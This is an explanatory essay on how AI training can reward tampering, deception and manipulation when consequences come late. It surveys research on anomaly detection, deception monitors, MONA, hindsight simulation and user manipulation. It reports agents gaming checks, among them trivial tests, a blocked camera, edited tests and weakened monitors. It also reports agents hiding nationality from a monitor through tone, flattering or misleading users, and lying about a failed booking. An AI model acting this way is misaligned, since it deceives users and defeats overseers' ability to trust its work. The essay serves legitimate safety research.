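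Roger and colleagues' techniques did better than simple alternatives on most of the four datasets, but could still be improved. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, reports that a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity sometimes learned to tell false readings from true ones. It adds that tampering may be considerably easier to detect than other things that a model knows and people don't.

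A related approach is to look for unusual reasons behind a normal-looking result. The model's internal activity may differ depending on whether the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there or because of a fake. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that there is no generally accepted definition of such a difference.

Researchers have tested the idea on "quirky" models, which answer accurately when a question begins with "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a simple detector that looked for the change in behaviour without any labelled examples of it. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 95% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. In a broader test, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, 2025) found that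 detectors worked well on some tasks but that none worked across all models and tasks. The paper concludes that they may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher. The quirky models also had no incentive to evade the detector, whereas an agent would if its reward depended on passing.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by training a second model, the monitor, along with the agent. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and looks for deception. A verifier, a fixed language model supported by automatic checks, then scores the monitor's report. The monitor gets 1 point for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −1 for making a false accusation or missing real deception. Confirmed deception lowers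 the agent's reward.

Li and colleagues prove that the agent does best by being honest if the verifier is perfect and the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by deceiving. This can still hold if the verifier's average scores are wrong by less than half a point. With errors of up to 0.4, an honest report of no deception might score −0.4 and a false accusation −0.6, so the honest report still scores higher. With errors of 0.6, the false accusation could score higher.

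The experiments used small models on role-playing, search and simulated shopping tasks. Compared with the strongest alternatives, the method did 26.0% better at reducing deception in role-playing, and it increased task success without deception by 15.3% on search and 39.8% on shopping. It still worked when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

Such a monitor would probably catch the agent that installs CUDA, because the record includes the instruction to discard error messages. The diamond's theft from the vault would be harder to catch. A full record of the vault's actions would include whatever replaced the diamond, but the monitor would have to recognise the theft among thousands of commands whose combined effect no human can follow.

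## Advice and plans whose consequences come later

A 25-year-old who asks an AI system how to save for retirement may have to wait 40 years to find out whether the advice was good. Even if the adviser is completely honest, the outcome isn't known yet, whereas the company got a false reading because the agent had switched off the alarm. Anyone who rates the advice now must either ignore its later effects or find a way to judge them without seeing them.

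### Forty years per attempt

If each savings plan took 40 years to score, a reinforcement learning run with 1,000 rounds would last 40,000 years. Testing many plans in parallel would give more scores per round but wouldn't shorten the run, because the model has to learn from each round's scores before the next round can start.

Christiano concludes that the reward has to include the overseer's own long-term expectations, so the overseer must predict what an action will lead to and judge how good that would be. In some sense this limits the agent's long-term planning to what the overseer can foresee, which Christiano accepts. But the overseer doesn't have to predict everything, because the agent can act first and the overseer can use the short-term consequences to help predict the rest.

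Such predictions are noisy. In Christiano's example, an overseer estimates how happy Alice will be in a year with and without a cup of coffee now, then subtracts one estimate from the other. If each estimate is typically off by 5 points on a 100-point scale, the difference is typically off by about 7 points. If the coffee really adds 0.1 points, that error is 70 times the effect. Christiano suggests asking the overseer directly which of two actions is better and by how much, hoping that the error will be small when the actions are similar. For example, someone comparing two pension funds that hold the same shares but charge different fees can tell which is better without knowing what either will be worth.

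### The GPT-4o update

The easiest way to handle delayed effects is to ignore them and reward whatever people like at the time. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

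The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, explained that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

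Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a restaurant. The user may give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up that evening, though the restaurant closes two years later. The thumbs-up was an honest reaction to the reply, but it contained no information about how the restaurant would do.

A useful signal can do harm if it has too much weight. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.4, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks get half the weight, the frank answer earns 0.75 and the flattering one 0.65. If clicks get 70% of the weight, the frank answer earns 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery.

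Before releasing the update, OpenAI asked testers to look at its tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some testers said that the model seemed slightly "off". But the update did well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and this persuaded OpenAI to launch it. The A/B tests had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on how users reacted at the time, and they missed the problem that some testers had sensed.

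OpenAI said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback. A company can measure satisfaction over weeks or months, which might have exposed the problem with this update. But it can't wait for a pension to mature before judging advice about it. Users may also stay satisfied because the system has changed what they expect.

### Rating advice after a simulated purchase

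If the real consequences take too long to appear, an overseer can look at simulated ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. One model gives advice, and another predicts what the user will do with it and how that will turn out. The person or model evaluating the advice sees this prediction before rating it.

Their main experiment was an online shop with three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified, but customers had to ask about the features. Each customer had an essential requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and could buy one product or nothing.

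A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the shop with the better service. A smaller model learned to be the chatbot from 10,000 of these choices. In one version, the customer chose before finding out whether the purchase met the requirement, and in the other, the customer chose afterward.

The researchers used a score they call true utility to measure how well customers actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Television A met the requirement at $1,860 and television C met it at $1,438, so buying A scores 0.77 and buying C scores 1. Television B cost $1,010, and its resolution was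 unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

The table gives averages for one small model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| When the customer gave feedback | How the chatbot learned | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the outcome | From a fixed set of comparisons | 0.95 | −0.51 |
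| Before learning the outcome | By producing new answers throughout training | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning the outcome | From a fixed set of comparisons | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| After learning the outcome | By producing new answers throughout training | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Their satisfaction was still near the top of the scale. Simulated restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern. Training on the shop alone also affected how the chatbots behaved elsewhere. On separate tests for invented facts, another small model averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

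Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in these two ways. Each person rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
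| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

An overseer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. People who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight higher first ratings also tended to make better purchases, but first ratings of the other chatbot had no significant relation to how well people did.

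In this study, the consequences came minutes after the advice, and whether the advice was good depended largely on a single fact about the product. Restaurants fail for many reasons, so even an owner who has just closed one may not know how to rate the advice to open it.

### When the simulation is wrong

Let s be a possible state of the world, such as one in which television B has 8K resolution, and let U(s) be what the purchase is worth in that state. Without hindsight, the customer judges the advice by

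the sum over all s of b(s | conversation) × U(s)

where b is the probability that the customer gives to s after the conversation. The chatbot can increase this sum by making false claims, which change b. With hindsight, the sum becomes

the sum over all s of P(s) × U(s)

where P comes from the simulator. If the simulator never sees the conversation, nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change P.

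Suppose there is a 30% chance that B has 8K resolution, and that buying B is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. On average, the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If a chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 95%, the purchase will seem to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but a simulator that uses the correct 30% will still give −0.4.

Now suppose the simulator wrongly uses 60%, which makes buying B worth 0.2. Buying nothing is worth 0, so if no other television is suitable, training teaches the chatbot to get customers to buy B, by lying if necessary, and they lose 0.4 on average. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's view, and lying to the customer indeed can't raise the 0.2. But training still favours whatever advice the simulator overrates.

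When the researchers replaced the large simulator with a weaker one, the chatbot's own small model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. With immediate feedback it was −0.71. This is weak evidence about long-term advice, because predicting how a pension will grow is much harder than working out whether a product meets a requirement.

An accurate simulation can also leave something out. In another case, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the customer required, A at $950 and B at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only A had them. The customer bought A, which met the requirement, and paid $180 more than necessary. Liang and colleagues attribute this to hindsight that covered only the chosen product, so the customer never learned about B. They also trained chatbots with feedback from customers who saw full information about all the products, but people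 who take real advice usually don't see how the alternatives would have turned out.

The simulation also has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but it can still shrink slowly. If the overseer gives each year 3% less weight than the year before, the first five years carry only 14% of the total weight, the first 40 carry 70%, and the first 152 carry 99%.

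### Judging a solution step by step

An overseer can judge each step of a plan as the agent takes it, instead of waiting for the consequences or simulating them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested this on mathematics, where it can be compared with checking final answers. The researchers had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral. They trained one scoring model on these labels and another only on whether the final answers were correct.

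Each scoring model then chose the solution it rated highest from 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, and the other did so 63.8% of the time. Judging steps shows where a solution goes wrong and exposes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on the scores, so it could not learn to exploit them.

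### How MONA rewards a step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines step-by-step judgement with reinforcement learning. Training considers only the reward for the current step (myopic optimisation), but that reward includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later (non-myopic approval). The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight. Christiano proposed a similar idea in 2014.

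When an agent in state sᵢ chooses an action aᵢ, the two kinds of training have different objectives:

| Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises | MONA maximises |
|---|---|
| r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected sum, over all later steps j, of γ^(j−i) × r(sⱼ, aⱼ) | r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In MONA, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Training works as follows:

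1. The agent takes one step.
2. The overseer rates the step, including how much it should help with the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that rating alone.
4. The agent takes the next step, which the overseer rates separately. Reward for this step has no effect on how training treats the one before.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to solve it. A language model rates the tests for whether they are valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program earns reward for passing the agent's own tests, with a small penalty for length, and this reward has ten times the weight of the reward for the tests. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get full marks, and that the agent's program passes 70%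 of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the penalty and setting γ to 1, the agent gets this much credit for its choice of tests:

| Tests | Rating of the tests | Reward for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA gives the first step no credit for what happens in the second, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests. This holds even if the overseer doesn't know the trick is possible. If the overseer valued thoroughness, thorough tests would earn more credit.

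Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for example by making a human believe that the step will turn out well. MONA also doesn't rule out that the agent finds a harmful plan by chance, or follows one for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

### Trivial tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

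Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the programming task, both agents were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. It then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, which passed all ten tests. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

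The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The agent first wrote a summary of the application, with a penalty if a monitor found any reference to nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Each decision scored +1 if it matched an answer key and −1 if it didn't. The researchers had built the key to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Comparing income with expenses matches the key 70% of the time, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

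The ordinary agent scored higher than that, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as very low, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4 either way.

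In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it and still conveyed it through tone. The researchers think this is because the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The monitor therefore probably didn't make the agent hide the information.

The third task took place on a small grid, usually four squares by four. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. It would earn 0.9 by pushing in one box in 10 moves, and 1.75 by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in, if this took 25 moves. The MONA agent learned to push in a single box. Agents blocked the camera more often as the researchers increased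 the number of future steps that training took into account. When the researchers started MONA with an agent that always blocked the camera, it learned to stop doing so.

Forecasts in this task didn't have to be perfect. Even when the researchers added large random errors to the approval, the agent usually did the task without blocking the camera if it looked ahead the right number of steps. When the forecasts were poor, it had to look further ahead to do the task at all.

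In the programming and loan tasks, the ordinary agents received the same ratings for their tests and summaries as the MONA agents did. Rating every step therefore isn't enough to prevent these tricks if rewards for later steps still count towards earlier ones.

### Forecasts that use outcomes

An overseer could try to improve a forecast by checking what a step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate model, which didn't change during training, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the other model to the decision in the answer key.

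They order the possible ways of forming approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer forms the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well the overseer could finish the task after this step | The agent can't learn a step that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The agent can't learn a step whose use the overseer can't see |
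| Asks a research team or a prediction market | Forecasters may expect a high reward because of a trick and not mention the trick |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulation or for real | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can exploit anything that the simulation includes |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

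Seeing outcomes made feedback better in the shop experiment because the agent there couldn't influence the outcome that the overseer saw. A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so telling the customer the actual resolution exposes a lie about it. In the loan task, however, the agent's summary influenced the decision that the overseer used as evidence. Christiano's suggestion that the overseer should look at short-term consequences first is therefore safe only to the extent that the agent can't arrange those consequences to look good to the overseer.

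Farquhar and colleagues think that for AI systems far more capable than humans, it will be safer to rely on foresight and use other methods against tricks that take only one step. MONA does not prevent such tricks. In the programming task, the agent could still store the expected answers in its program. A flattering reply is also a single step, so if OpenAI had used MONA with users' clicks as the approval, GPT-4o would have had the same incentive to flatter. Showing users how the advice turned out might have helped more.

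Dividing a task into smaller steps gives the overseer less to judge at once. Each step must be too small to do unacceptable harm on its own, and Farquhar and colleagues note that this may be a severe constraint for very capable systems.

### Good plans that earn no approval

MONA withholds reward from every plan the overseer can't foresee, including the good ones. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent to learn AlphaGo's Move 37 this way, because the move's value surprised human experts. A retirement adviser trained with MONA would likewise have no incentive to learn an investment strategy that works for reasons its overseer can't follow. Christiano described this competitive disadvantage to Dai.

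The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer can accurately estimate how well a task would end if a human expert took over after the next step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the step with the best estimate does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it may find steps that the expert would recognise as good but wouldn't have thought of. If the estimates instead assume the best possible continuation, the agent's plan is also the best possible. Estimates that accurate are hard to get for advice about the next 40 years.

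Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of early 2025, but they see a use for MONA when a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They imagine an agent that is being trained to make money and discovers that it can email ransomware. A program that scans outgoing code detects the ransomware, and the developer penalises the agent each time. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

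## A user whose judgement the system changes

An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence how the overseer rates its current step, and one way to do that is to change the overseer. Suppose a user who wants to stop losing money on bets asks a chatbot for help, and the chatbot's reward is the rating the user gives it a month later. The chatbot could get the top rating without helping in three ways:

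- It convinces the user that they have been winning, although they have been losing.
- It turns the user into someone who cares more about the excitement of betting than about the money.
- It gets into the company's database and changes the rating.

If the chatbot has only persuaded the user, checking the bank statement would correct the user's verdict. If it has changed the user's preferences, the bank statement makes no difference, because the user knows about the losses and no longer minds them. If it has altered the database, it has changed the company's record of the user's opinion without changing the opinion itself.

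A corrupted sensor falsifies o(h), the evidence that the judge J receives. In this case, though, the evidence can be complete and accurate, but the action changes J or the verdict J delivers.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran an early experiment on persuasion in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to earn approval, then compared how well people could judge the models' work before and after the training.

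In a reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long text and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the text. In a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

The training reward came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For reading, the researchers used either a model trained on people's verdicts in a similar task or one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they gave the reward if a program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

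| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Random guessing in the reading task would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators in the top row ended up doing worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both times, so they hadn't become careless.

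Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its programs also became harder to read. One of them passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to find because it was in a clearly separate function.

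### What was wrong with the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut the texts off so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened versions didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the text, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether the answer was right. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

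When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the programming task, the training setup had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

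Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. The critics object that the paper doesn't mention this choice. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

The critics seem right about the reading task. Real people did approve more wrong answers after the training, but the experiment mainly shows what a model learns when it can't find the right answer and its reward depends only on sounding right. That problem called for a better check, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give both models the text.

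### Siding with the grader

A model can learn to infer what its grader wants, rather than just learning particular tricks that earn approval, and this lets it adjust to a new grader. Checking results alone can't detect this as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, because a model that pursues the grader's approval then behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's goal.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

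| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader therefore changed its behaviour by 16 percentage points earlier in training and by 78 points later. The researchers also tested conflicts over coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

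These versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that people used. The grader was also automated, and the model had no opportunity to persuade it. The study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on the grader, but not that such a model would try to change the grader.

### Rewards from susceptible users

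A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can learn which users to treat differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, they collected new conversations with the updated model for the next round.

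In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as a cigarette. Those who tried it enjoyed it, and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Its advice changed the state of mind in which users later judged it. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

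In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while still advising everyone else appropriately. It told the groups apart by background information that described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the information didn't describe them as gullible.

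A small calculation shows why training produces this. Suppose susceptible users give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90% of the time and to good advice 30% of the time. For other users, the rates are 10% and 70%.

| What the chatbot does | Average share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, and the company would notice. Targeting the 2% raises the average by only 1.2 points, but it earns the highest reward available. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The researchers also ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which didn't detect the change either.

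The therapy users preferred encouragement from the start, so the chatbot exploited their preferences without changing them. The GPT-4o update flattered so many users that OpenAI withdrew it within days, but a version that targeted only some users could have lasted much longer.

### Which Bob decides?

When a system does change what someone wants, it becomes unclear what a good result is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a user called Bob. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then does nothing, he returns to his original views. Bob values the two actions differently in each state:

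| Bob's state of mind | Value of doing nothing | Value of showing a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Let θₜ be Bob's state of mind at step t, and let R_θ(a) be the value that Bob in state θ gives to action a. To decide what the system should do, its designer has to add up the values over all the steps, and therefore has to choose which Bob supplies them. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

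| Who judges each step | What the system maximises | Never shows conspiracy theories | Always shows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | the sum of R_θ₀(aₜ) | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | the sum of R_θₜ(aₜ) | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | the sum of R_θ₃(aₜ) | 30 | 300 |

If the original Bob judges, the system leaves him alone. If Bob judges each step as he experiences it, the system accepts a loss of 100 at the first step to change him into someone who will be pleased with every later step. With only two steps, influencing him would be worse than doing nothing, with a total of 0 against 20. If Bob judges everything at the end, influencing him is better even with a single step, because the new Bob gives it 100 and the original Bob would have given inaction 10.

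Carroll and colleagues argue that this choice is already built into existing systems, though it is unstated. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles the middle row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles the bottom row.

As with MONA, if Bob judges each step as it happens, making the system look fewer steps ahead removes its incentive to convert him, but doesn't prevent influence that works immediately. For example, a misleading headline gets a click right away and loses the reader's trust only later.

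### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic has looked for signs of such influence among its own users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | A typical severe case | Rate |
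|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms the user's theory that the authorities are following them | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide who is right and wrong in a relationship | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user asks Claude what to do at every turn and sends the messages it writes | 1 in 6,000 |

In a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Milder cases were more common, and their rate depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

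These figures measure the potential for harm. In many of these conversations, the user already held the belief and asked Claude to confirm it. Evidence that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and evidence that a user had acted inconsistently with their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude.

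The researchers also classified more than half a million conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When users appeared to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, which they often said they regretted, the share fell below average. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average.

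Waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating, which worked well in the experiment with simulated shops, would therefore help with only some of these cases. If a user loses a friend after sending a message that Claude wrote, they can report that the advice was bad, but a user who still believes in the conspiracy will give the same high rating a month later.

The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The potential for distortion became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people began to leave ratings.

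### Altering the grader

Agents have also changed the systems used to judge them, as Claude models did when they edited the tests in ImpossibleBench. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems meant to monitor them.

Tampering with the tests, the ratings or the monitor is the easiest of the three problems to describe and often the easiest to fix. A company can keep all of them on a machine that the agent can't write to, and compare them with a saved copy. It can't protect a user's mind in the same way, because the user has to read the chatbot's answer to judge it.

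### Asking an outside judge

If a chatbot can influence its users, the company could let someone other than those users decide which conversations to train it on. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best and none worked reliably.

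The most worrying result came when the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The outside judge recognised a false claim more easily than an unhelpful suggestion.

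Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, which could have made the company more confident in a model that was still harmful.

An outside judge has one clear advantage over a user, because the chatbot usually has no information about the particular person or model that will judge it and so can't adapt to that judge's weaknesses. It can still learn what works on judges in general. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled even though they were outsiders with no stake in the answer.

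A judge trained on people's preferences may also share their blind spots. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, such as requests to be told what to do. They used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. The preference model was less of a problem than users' own ratings, but it did little to prevent such answers.

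### Fixing the judgement beforehand

Another reply is to decide the verdict before the system can influence anyone. This works well against persuasion when there is a right answer. In the reading task, several people without a time limit had decided which answers were correct before any model argued about them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead of using a stand-in for human approval, accuracy improved, and the model's wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

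For preferences, holding the judgement fixed means letting the earlier self decide, as in the top row of Bob's totals. This protects Bob if he starts with his original views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest by chance, it will try to win him back, because his earlier self would have wanted that. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every year doesn't help if the system has kept his views the same.

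Letting the earlier self decide still leaves the system with an incentive to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he becomes.

A more cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the outcome to having no system. In Bob's case, this rule permits no action, since his original self objects to any conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose preferences count, and each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be much use.

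### Teaching also changes people

The strictest rules against changing a user's judgement would also forbid good teaching. A student who learns to recognise a weak argument will judge essays differently afterwards, including some they once admired. Most people would want an AI tutor to have this effect.

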